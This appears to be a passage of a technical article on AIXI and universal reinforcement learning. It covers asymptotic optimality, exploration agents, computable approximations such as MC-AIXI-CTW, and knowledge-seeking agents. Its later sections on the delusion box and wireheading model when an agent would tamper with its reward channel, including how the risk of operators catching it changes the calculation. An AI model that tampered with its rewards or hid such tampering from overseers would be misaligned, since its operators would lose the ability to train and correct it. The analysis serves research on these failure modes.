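Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but ruling out such machines would require a definition of a natural one, and no accepted definition exists. Markus Müller tried to find a definition by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, and proved that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

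Another proposal is to require that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program. This still leaves the reference machine to be chosen. It also offers limited protection against dogma, because the length of the program that simulates the dogmatic machine depends mainly on the complexity of the policy $\pi$. A policy such as doing nothing is very simple, so that program can be short.

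### Learning to act well eventually

A criterion that doesn't depend on the machine would ask whether the agent acts well in the end, whatever its prior. For the true environment $\mu$, asymptotic optimality requires the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own value to vanish:

$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

The strong form requires the gap to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. The weak form requires only that the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) describes weak asymptotic optimality as the only known criterion for general environments that is neither trivial nor subjective.

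Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. His key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

AIXI can stop exploring even without traps or a strange machine. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns prior weight 1/2 to the case where action 1 gives 0 forever and spreads the rest over the possible values of $i$, with less weight on later ones. Its discount factor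 is 0.9.

At step 0, trying action 1 once has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for staying with action 0, so the agent has to explore early on. Suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. The "never" hypothesis then has weight 102/103. Another attempt lowers the agent's value by about a tenth if action 1 never gives a reward, and the chance that it does is too small to compensate. The value of another attempt is therefore at most about 0.455, below the 0.5 for action 0, so the agent stops trying action 1 for good. If action 1 starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent never finds out, and its value stays 0.5 below that of the best policy.

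Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal under a computable discount function. Consider an environment where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", or its value would keep falling short of 0.5. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so its history is the same in both environments, and in the second its value remains at least 0.25 below the optimal value.

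They also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, since a computable environment can simulate the policy and reward whichever action the policy doesn't take. With the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, which make the agent look ahead roughly in proportion to its age, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

### Two agents that keep exploring

An agent can avoid the impossibility result for the strong form by making random choices. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores less and less often, but with probability 1 it still explores infinitely many times.

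In Thompson sampling, a method from the 1930s for choosing between uncertain options, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if that environment were the true one. After one effective horizon, it draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class.

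Thompson sampling works because the weight of the true environment doesn't fall to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. In the example with three environments and $q = 1/4$, Environment 2 has weight 1/4, so a Thompson sampler tries b on one draw in four, while AIXI never tries it. If Environment 2 is the true one, the sampler needs four draws on average to find the better action.

Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling lacks the strong form, because it can keep running failed experiments forever, each losing a fixed amount of value. They leave open whether it has the weak form, but later papers, including the one by Aslanides and colleagues, describe it as weakly optimal.

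Thompson sampling can also be wasteful. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.999 every time, and exactly one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, a Bayesian agent that stays with the first machine loses 0.1 compared with the best choice, while a Thompson sampler loses about 50 because it searches for the machine that pays 1. Not exploring prevents the Bayesian agent from being asymptotically optimal, but it is clearly the better policy over such a short period.

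Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces it as an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. The paper measures learning by the relative entropy between the agent's weights before and after a percept. For every length $m$, Inq finds the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain. It takes the next step of such a plan with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Otherwise it takes the action that AIXI would take.

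Inq decides again at every step whether to continue with a plan, so it never commits to a long one. In the three-environment example, action a gives no information and action b gives about 0.81 bits. With the settings used in the paper's experiments, Inq tries b with probability at least one half at each step.

A prior with finite entropy leaves the agent only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring falls to zero. As this happens, the agent's predictions become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps, including actions it doesn't take. The proof requires that the agent's effective horizon stay bounded, as it does under geometric discounting.

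Inq is incomputable, so experiments used a simplified version in small grid worlds with a single source of reward. On a 20 by 20 grid, this version outperformed Thompson sampling and did about as well as BayesExp, an older agent that explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough. On a 10 by 10 grid, all three did about equally well.

### The cost of trying everything

Both Thompson sampling and Inq will eventually try b in Environment 3 as well, and receive no reward from then on. This doesn't violate asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy from its present position. Every policy earns 0 in a trap, so the agent does as well as the best one.

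Cohen and colleagues show in their 2020 paper that this outcome is general. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or reach a point after which it no longer has any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated, in the sense that it can no longer destroy itself. For a capable agent in the real world, such incapacitation would be a severe loss of power.

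The proof starts from a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose the agent has carried out some plan $n$ times and never does so again, although the opportunity keeps returning. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent next carries out the plan, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart from its history. To be optimal in the second environment, it has to try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt.

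The agent therefore carries out every computable plan infinitely often in every recurring situation. If each attempt at a plan has at least a 0.001 probability of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is below one in 20,000. A slightly weaker theorem applies to the weak form of optimality.

One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question without taking the risk. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. The paper concludes that AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable and proposes leaving exploration to a trusted mentor.

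Their theorem doesn't establish how soon the disaster comes, and it assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment. An agent that could rule out most environments where an untested action suddenly brings very high reward would not have to test for them. But this requires a prior that excludes some computable environments, and the universal prior excludes none. Exploration is safer when the agent can always recover most of the value it has lost. Leike and colleagues show that in this case, if the discount function is also well behaved, Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero.

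### Agents inside the hypotheses

A dogmatic prior requires someone to choose a strange machine, but in a 2016 blog post the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could mislead an agent even on an ordinary one. Some short programs simulate universes, because simple laws can produce a complicated world. Intelligent beings could evolve in such a world and might work out that someone elsewhere uses part of their universe as a source of predictions. If they cared about that person's decisions, they would have a reason to control the predictions.

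The simulated beings would plan to predict some agent's percepts correctly until their program had gained weight, and then to make false predictions when an important decision depended on them. The true hypothesis needs a program that specifies both the laws of physics and the location of the agent's sensors in the universe. Christiano suggested that the simulated beings' program might need fewer bits, because they can concentrate on the agents whose decisions matter most.

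The outcome depends on which of the two programs is shorter, and by how many bits. Nobody can compute these lengths.

The bounds on prediction errors still hold. If the true environment is deterministic and can be described in 500 bits, no set of manipulators can cause more than 500 wrong predictions. That limits the harm to a predictor, but one wrong prediction may be enough for an agent to make an irreversible mistake. The manipulators could also confine their false predictions to actions that the agent then avoids, as the dogmatic prior does, so the agent would never receive a percept that refutes them.

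Another reply is that two limits on the simulated beings make manipulation harder, though they don't rule it out. The beings would have to divide their influence among all the agents they wanted to deceive, which reduces their weight in each case. AIXI is also incomputable, so beings in a computable world could only approximate how it would respond to their output.

Cole Wyeth's sequence of forum posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, argues more generally that researchers should make informal claims about AIXI's limitations rigorous within the theory of AIXI. It predicts that many of the problems can be repaired within the theory or will not arise in practice. A rigorous version of Christiano's argument would at least need to bound the weight of the manipulating programs relative to that of the true environment.

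## Approximating AIXI on a real computer

No program can compute AIXI's formula exactly, but some incomputable problems are much further from computable than others. Leike and Hutter measure this distance with the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the help a computer would need to solve them.

### How far AIXI is from computable

The first level contains computable problems, for which some program always stops with the right answer. The second contains limit-computable problems, for which some program prints one guess after another and settles on the right answer after finitely many changes, but nobody can tell whether the latest change was the last. Determining whether a given program ever stops is limit-computable, because one can guess "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it stops.

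On the third level, the guessing program also needs an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether any given ordinary program stops. The fourth level requires an oracle that does the same for programs that use the first oracle. An ordinary computer can approach the answers on the second level, but not those on higher levels.

Solomonoff's predictions are on the second level. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate his prior by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once it has printed the given string. This total can only rise, but a prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can rise or fall as it converges.

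AIXI also has to choose an action, which raises the level. Suppose two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5. Their estimates might be 0.499 and 0.501, then 0.5001 and 0.4999, and so on, with the higher estimate switching between the actions forever. The guess for the best action would never settle, even though both actions are equally good.

Accepting a small loss solves this problem. The agent can keep its current choice unless another action looks better by a fixed margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, every switch brings a real improvement, so the switching stops. Leike and Hutter's proof gets the same effect by rounding the values to a finite grid. They add that the permitted loss $\varepsilon$ can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate.

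An infinite future adds a further difficulty. Hutter's original definition for this case counts rewards only in histories that never end, while some environments in the mixture may stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. The original definition selects the second action. Leike and Hutter instead count each reward when it arrives, which selects the first and also lowers the level:

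| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a computable environment that never ends | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, original definition | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI with an infinite future, every reward counted | 3 | 2 |

The numbers are upper bounds, but Leike and Hutter also prove that exact AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal machine. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI does, and 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment would have some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. AIXI would learn to predict its own rewards, so its expected value would fall below $w$. But deviating would be worth at least $w$, so AIXI would have to deviate from its own behavior, which is impossible.

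### AIXItl

A limit-computable agent's guess eventually becomes right, but there is no bound on how long this takes. Hutter therefore constructed AIXItl, a version that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per action.

A simple way to apply these limits would be to keep AIXI's formula and drop all longer or slower environments from the mixture. The agent would still have to search the whole planning tree. Hutter notes that in chess such an agent would outperform only brute-force search programs, which play very badly in any reasonable time.

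AIXItl instead compares complete agents. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will collect under the universal mixture. A program could be chosen just because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl considers only programs formally proven never to overestimate this reward.

The agent first generates every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind. It discards programs longer than $l$. At each step it runs the remaining programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate, so it may follow a different program each time.

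*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* defines the comparison class as every program within the limits on length and time whose estimates have a proof of length at most $l_P$. AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program in this class. AIXItl would therefore rank a mediocre chess program above an excellent one if the mediocre program had the higher proven estimate.

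*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* gives AIXItl's computation time per action as of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. With $l = 100$ and a microsecond for each program, a single action would take about 40 quadrillion years, and a useful agent would need a program far longer than 100 bits. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) suggests viewing practical systems as doing something similar to AIXItl, but with a heuristic search suited to their environments and rewards. AIXItl is proof that an agent with this guarantee can be computable, but it doesn't help in choosing the heuristics.

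### MC-AIXI-CTW

Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, Marcus Hutter, William Uther and David Silver built the first approximation that ran on an ordinary workstation. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, published as a journal article in 2011, replaces both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation. It uses context tree weighting (CTW) instead of the universal mixture and Monte Carlo tree search instead of the full planning tree.

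The hypotheses are prediction suffix trees. Such a tree looks at the most recent bits of the history and uses them to select a probability for the next bit. One tree might use the same probability after every history, while another might distinguish histories that end in 0 from those that end in 1. The trees learn these probabilities by counting. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a given context, the probability of a 1 is

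$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses start with more weight. With a maximum depth of 2, there are five trees. The tree that ignores the context has a one-bit code and a weight of 1/2, and the other four have three-bit codes and weights of 1/8 each.

The string 1001 shows one weighting step. The first two bits, 10, only provide a context. The third bit is a 0, to which every tree gave probability 1/2, so the weights don't change. The fourth bit follows the context 00. Three of the trees, with a total weight of 3/4, don't look at the second-last bit when the last one is 0. They have already counted one zero in this situation, so they give a 1 the probability 1/4. The other two trees have never seen the context 00 and give it 1/2. The mixture's prediction is

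$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{16}$$

The fourth bit is in fact a 1. Bayes' rule raises the weight of the two trees that distinguish 00 from 1/4 to 2/5.

Listing the trees soon becomes impossible, since there are 458,330 of them at depth 5 and the experiments used depths of up to 96. CTW gets exactly the same mixture from a single tree that stores the counts for every context. It computes two probabilities for the bits seen at each node: $P_{\text{count}}$, from the counts at that node alone, and $P$, the weighted probability, which also takes account of longer contexts:

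$$P(\text{node}) = \tfrac{1}{2} P_{\text{count}}(\text{node}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{left child})\, P(\text{right child})$$

At the maximum depth, $P$ equals $P_{\text{count}}$. Each new bit affects only the nodes on one path through the tree, so the computation per bit grows in proportion to the depth, not the number of hypotheses. The agent includes its own actions in the context but doesn't predict them. It keeps a separate tree for each bit of the percept.

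To plan, the agent simulates possible futures by drawing percepts from this mixture. Each simulation follows branches of a search tree that look promising or have rarely been tried, then adds a node and plays random actions up to the horizon. The agent uses the total reward to update the averages along the path. In one of the test mazes, with 4 actions and 16 observations, 500 simulations were enough, whereas a full tree of 8 steps would have about 280 trillion branches even without counting different rewards.

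### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In Tiger, the agent stands before two doors, one hiding gold worth 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of −6.5, but after two matching reports it is about +6.7, so the agent has to learn to listen more than once. In Extended Tiger, the agent can hear the tiger only while seated and must stand up before opening a door.

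Each agent explored first, and its average reward was then measured over 5,000 steps with exploration switched off. The table shows how much experience and computing time each agent needed to come close to optimal play. The last column gives results with a simpler planner in place of the tree search. This planner compares first actions by following each with random moves.

| Problem | Steps of experience | Seconds per decision | Average reward | With simpler planner |
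|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The opponent in rock-paper-scissors always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper for a certain win. The agent reached this strategy's average of 0.25 per round. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, the most the agent could win against its opponent was 1/18 per round, or about 0.056.

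Veness and colleagues' learning curves show that the agent matched or beat two older learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on these eight problems. Active-LZ improved steadily but much more slowly, and it could not run on tic-tac-toe because it had to list every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most problems but became too slow for long runs.

The simpler planner did almost as well on most of the problems, so the problems mainly tested how well the agent could learn a model. Only Extended Tiger clearly required planning several steps ahead, and there the simpler planner earned about the same average reward as an agent that only listened.

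The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ states, in which the agent sensed only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it kept improving with more experience and more simulations. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. The agent planned only four steps ahead, and its 96-bit context covered fewer than four past steps because each step took 26 bits.

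CTW works well only if recent bits are enough to predict the next one. Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They proved that the average squared error in the agent's value estimates goes to zero in environments that depend on a fixed number of recent steps and whose rules don't change.

The greater departure from AIXI was that the experimenters made the approximation take random actions, because it could not plan far enough ahead to explore sufficiently on its own. The probability of a random action started between 0.9 and 0.9999 and gradually declined.

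### Richer hypotheses and learned predictors

Veness and colleagues proposed replacing the most recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history. For example, a tree could then branch on whether a ghost had appeared in the last 50 steps, and the efficient weighting would still work. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng develop the link between AIXI and logical descriptions of the history in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022).

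Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues ran programs on universal Turing machines and trained several kinds of networks to predict the output. If the programs are random, short ones come up more often, just as they get more weight in the universal prior. A network that minimised its average prediction loss over such data would have to make the same predictions as Solomonoff's mixture. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can predict without searching through programs.

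Their results suggest that this data helps networks learn general prediction strategies. However, *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) reports a serious weakness in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They often did best on sequences no longer than those in training, but often did worst on longer ones. A possible cause is how they encoded positions, since they had never seen a position beyond 256. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) also studies the robustness of learned universal predictors. These networks only predict, so an agent built on them would still need a planner.

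### A universal agent without a model

Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the agent learns how much reward its actions lead to without predicting the percepts that follow. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments. The agent, AIQI, applies universal induction to its own returns, the discounted sums of future rewards.

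A return is known only after its rewards have arrived. AIQI therefore counts only the rewards from the first $H$ steps and inserts past returns into the history only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cutoff after 44 steps changes the return by less than 1 percent of the maximum. AIQI then needs at least 44 predictors, one for each position in the $N$-step cycle. At each step, it usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

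Kim and Lee prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, AIQI's value under suitable settings comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable and stays there, with probability 1. AIXI has no such guarantee for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. But AIQI never stops exploring, so in the earlier example with three environments it would eventually try action b even if this ended all reward.

The proof also requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true distribution of its returns, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Such an oracle can be limit-computable. Their method also yields a result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions.

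### Can an incomputable ideal guide practice?

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal model is useless unless an ordinary computer can at least approximate it in the limit. AIXI meets this condition if we accept a small loss of value. But the condition sets no time limit, and Hutter describes the convergence as too slow for direct practical use.

Tom Sterkenburg raised a stronger objection in 2018. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) summarises it, no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. One reason is the earlier result that every computable predictor, however large or fast, fails forever on some computable sequence.

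*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the ideal and notes that several limit-computable predictors dominate all computable ones. This doesn't answer Sterkenburg, because those predictors are incomputable too. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proposes a prior over universal machines as an ideal for systems that learn how to learn, but concedes that it is just as incomputable and that its suggestions may be equally impractical.

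A more modest defence treats AIXI as a standard for comparison. Veness and colleagues compare it to the minimax principle, which defines the best move in a game ignoring computing time but still helps programmers write game-playing programs. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) calls AIXI a well-defined upper bound on rational behaviour, though the bound holds only relative to a chosen prior.

MC-AIXI-CTW supports this modest defence. Context tree weighting and the search method already existed, and AIXI provided the scheme for combining them, which was to weight hypotheses by simplicity and then plan using the weighted mixture. AIXI's optimality did not carry over to the approximation, which needed new theorems for a much smaller class of environments.

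## The delusion box and the modification of observations

Veness and colleagues tested their approximation of AIXI on mazes and card games, where the agent could raise its reward only by playing better. An agent in the physical world could also raise it by holding a picture in front of its camera or reprogramming the device that issues its rewards. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies such shortcuts with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own percepts.

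Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, had made a similar argument earlier. According to the forum entry *Delusion Box*, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not use rewards to train it to do what they wanted. Researchers call this kind of control wireheading, after rats in a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner that neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through a wire.

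### How the box works

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a box that sits between this world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program $d_t$ for the box. If the inner environment sends the percept $e'_t$, the agent receives

$$e_t = d_t(e'_t)$$

At first the program passes every percept through unchanged. The agent can replace the program at any step with one that changes the reward, the observation or both. The inner environment has no access to the program.

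The box and the inner environment together still form an ordinary environment, so AIXI's definition applies unchanged. The agent is not told that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box's existence probable enough for their arguments. This assumption can fail, because AIXI may stop exploring before it has discovered what its actions can do. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because most of the arguments are not formal proofs.

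### Four agents and what they do with the box

The comparison covers four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but have different goals. Each has a utility function, which assigns a number to every history, and a rule for how much each future step counts. AIXI is a reward-seeking agent, whose utility is the latest reward.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
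| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | The next $m$ steps, equally | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, but each step of delay halves the value | Writes percepts that meet the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest percept, otherwise 0 | The next $m$ steps, equally | Writes percepts that are easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the mixture's probability for the history | Only the step $m$ steps ahead | No lasting use |

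For the reward-seeking agent, let $P$ be its probability that a box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use one. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if every world without a box gives the maximum reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

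If honest work earns 0.9 per step, the threshold is about 0.91. If it earns 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent's goal depends only on percepts, so percepts displayed by the box can satisfy it. The agent can reach the goal only once, and reaching it sooner is worth more. Suppose reaching it would take ten steps without the box, while the box could display the required percepts in three. If $P$ is the probability that the box works, using it is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, and not using it is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore chooses the box if $P$ is above 1/128.

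The prediction-seeking agent makes errors while it learns about the world, roughly as many as the number of bits needed to describe the true environment. Suppose that description takes 500 bits, and all environments with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$. By Ring and Orseau's estimate, the agent needs only about 20 errors to become convinced that it has a box, but about 500 to learn how its world works. Once convinced, it makes the box print a constant sequence, which it can predict without further errors.

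The same numbers explain why the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box. Its utility rises as the mixture's probability for its history falls, which happens whenever a percept refutes hypotheses that were consistent with the earlier history. Percepts that the agent writes for itself refute none of the environments that contain a box, because all of those environments predict them. With the box permanently on, the probability of the history can't fall below $2^{-20}$, whereas percepts from the inner environment can push it down towards $2^{-500}$. Ring and Orseau argue this only for an agent that knows the true environment, but they expect the learning agent to behave similarly.

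In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't add new knowledge to the world by manipulating it, because the agent already knows what it is adding. This does not protect rewards from manipulation.

The four agents also differ in how much information they still receive about the world. The reward-seeking agent can change the reward and leave the rest of the percept intact, so it keeps receiving information and can reason as well as before. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still think clearly. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, so they can no longer see the world as it is.

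### When building a box is worth the effort

Ring and Orseau's agents get the box for free. In practice an agent would probably have to build one, by learning how its reward hardware works and gaining access to it. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, the finished box gives 1, and building it takes ten steps without any reward. Over $n$ steps, working earns $0.9n$ and building earns $n - 10$. Building is better once

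$$n - 10 > 0.9n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > 100$$

With 50 steps left, the agent earns 45 by working and 40 by building, so it works. With 1,000 steps left, it earns 900 by working and 990 by building. Under geometric discounting the agent builds if $\gamma^{10} > 0.9$, which requires a discount factor above 0.9895, or an effective horizon of about 95 steps.

An observer who saw only the agent with a short horizon would conclude that it was honest. Shortening the horizon of a more capable agent would also keep it working, but the agent could no longer carry out long projects. Raising the reward for honest work helps to some extent. At 0.99 per step, the break-even point rises to 1,000 steps. It disappears only if honest work always earns the maximum reward, but then good work and perfect work earn the same.

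Doubt about whether the box will work only increases the number of steps $n$ needed to make building it worthwhile. If the box works with probability $p$, and the agent otherwise returns to its job after ten wasted steps, building gives more expected reward when $n > 10 + 90/p$. This bound is 190 steps for $p = 0.5$ and 910 for $p = 0.1$. Ring and Orseau's threshold of 0.91 is much stricter because they assume a perfect reward in every world without a box.

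The danger of permanent loss has a stronger effect. Suppose the operators catch the agent with probability $q$ while it is building, and cut off its reward forever. Building is then worth $(1-q)(n-10)$. At $q = 0.05$ the break-even point is 190 steps, but at $q = 0.1$ or more building is never the better choice, however long the horizon. The agent's decision depends on its own estimate of $q$, which depends on its prior as well as on the operators' precautions.

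### Knowledge as the only goal

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau develops the knowledge-seeking agent further and places it halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. Like the predictor, it needs no teacher to supply rewards, but it chooses actions as AIXI does.

In a deterministic world, every percept either agrees with a hypothesis or refutes it. Suppose eight hypotheses remain, each with weight 1/8, and all of them include a delusion box. Opening a door would reveal one of four objects, each predicted by two hypotheses, so the agent could discard six hypotheses whatever it saw, leaving a total weight of 1/4. Pressing a button would turn on a red or a green light, each predicted by four hypotheses, leaving a weight of 1/2. Writing a chosen picture into its own camera would rule out none of the hypotheses. The agent therefore opens the door, since that eliminates the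 most hypotheses.

If the possible percepts have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$ under the mixture, the expected remaining weight is $p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots$. Aslanides and colleagues therefore call this version the Square agent. A variant, the Shannon agent, uses minus the logarithm of the probability as its utility, so the door is worth 2 bits, the button 1 bit and the picture 0 bits.

The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have to trade exploration against reward, because exploration is its goal. It therefore avoids a failure possible for AIXI, which can settle for a safe reward and never learn that a better one exists. Orseau proves that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, a guarantee that AIXI lacks. Optimality here is defined by the agent's own utility, so the agent eventually explores as well as it could if it had known the true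 environment.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that a knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to a trap where every action leads to the same percept. This follows from the agent's formula, because a percept that every remaining hypothesis predicts eliminates none of them. The trap would suit a prediction-seeking agent, which could predict its whole future perfectly once inside.

### Telling information from noise

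The original Shannon agent works properly only in deterministic worlds. If a detuned television shows one of 256 random patterns at each step, each pattern makes the history 256 times less probable. The agent counts this as 8 bits of information at every step, even if all its hypotheses agree that the patterns are random and none loses weight. Orseau says that the agent might stare at such a screen forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. Ring and Orseau's delusion box runs a fixed function, but if its program could draw random numbers, the agent could use the box to make noise that it would also count as information.

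Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repair this by changing what the agent counts. Their agent, KL-KSA, scores a percept by how much it reduces the entropy of the weights $w(\nu \mid h_t)$, which measures the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. The letters KL stand for Kullback-Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy. Before an action, the expected gain is

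$$\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_t)\, \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi)$ measures how far the prediction of candidate $\nu$ for the next percept differs from that of the mixture. If all candidates make the same prediction, every term is zero, however random the percept.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads nine times out of ten, and the agent considers both equally likely. The mixture gives heads a probability of 0.7. The Shannon agent expects 0.88 bits from the next flip, while KL-KSA expects only 0.15 bits, the portion that is information about which coin it is. After a few hundred flips of a fair coin, the Shannon agent still expects about 1 bit per flip, while KL-KSA expects almost none.

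If KL-KSA starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses, it can gain at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, over its lifetime. The Shannon agent counts 8 bits for every pattern on the detuned television, while KL-KSA counts none if its hypotheses agree that the patterns are random.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter show that KL-KSA learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, provided the environment class contains all computable stochastic environments. AIXI has no such guarantee, whereas KL-KSA will try an untested action if it expects to learn enough from it. They also show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

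Aslanides and colleagues built all three versions and compared them in small grid worlds. When one tile produced uniformly random percepts, the Square and Shannon agents became "hooked on noise" and neglected the rest of the maze. A reward dispenser that paid out at random had a similar effect under a simple model in which only its location was unknown. Once found, the dispenser was the only remaining source of randomness, and the Square and Shannon agents stayed there. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and wandered about. Under a richer model in which the walls were also unknown, KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two.

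### Why such an agent is neither useful nor safe

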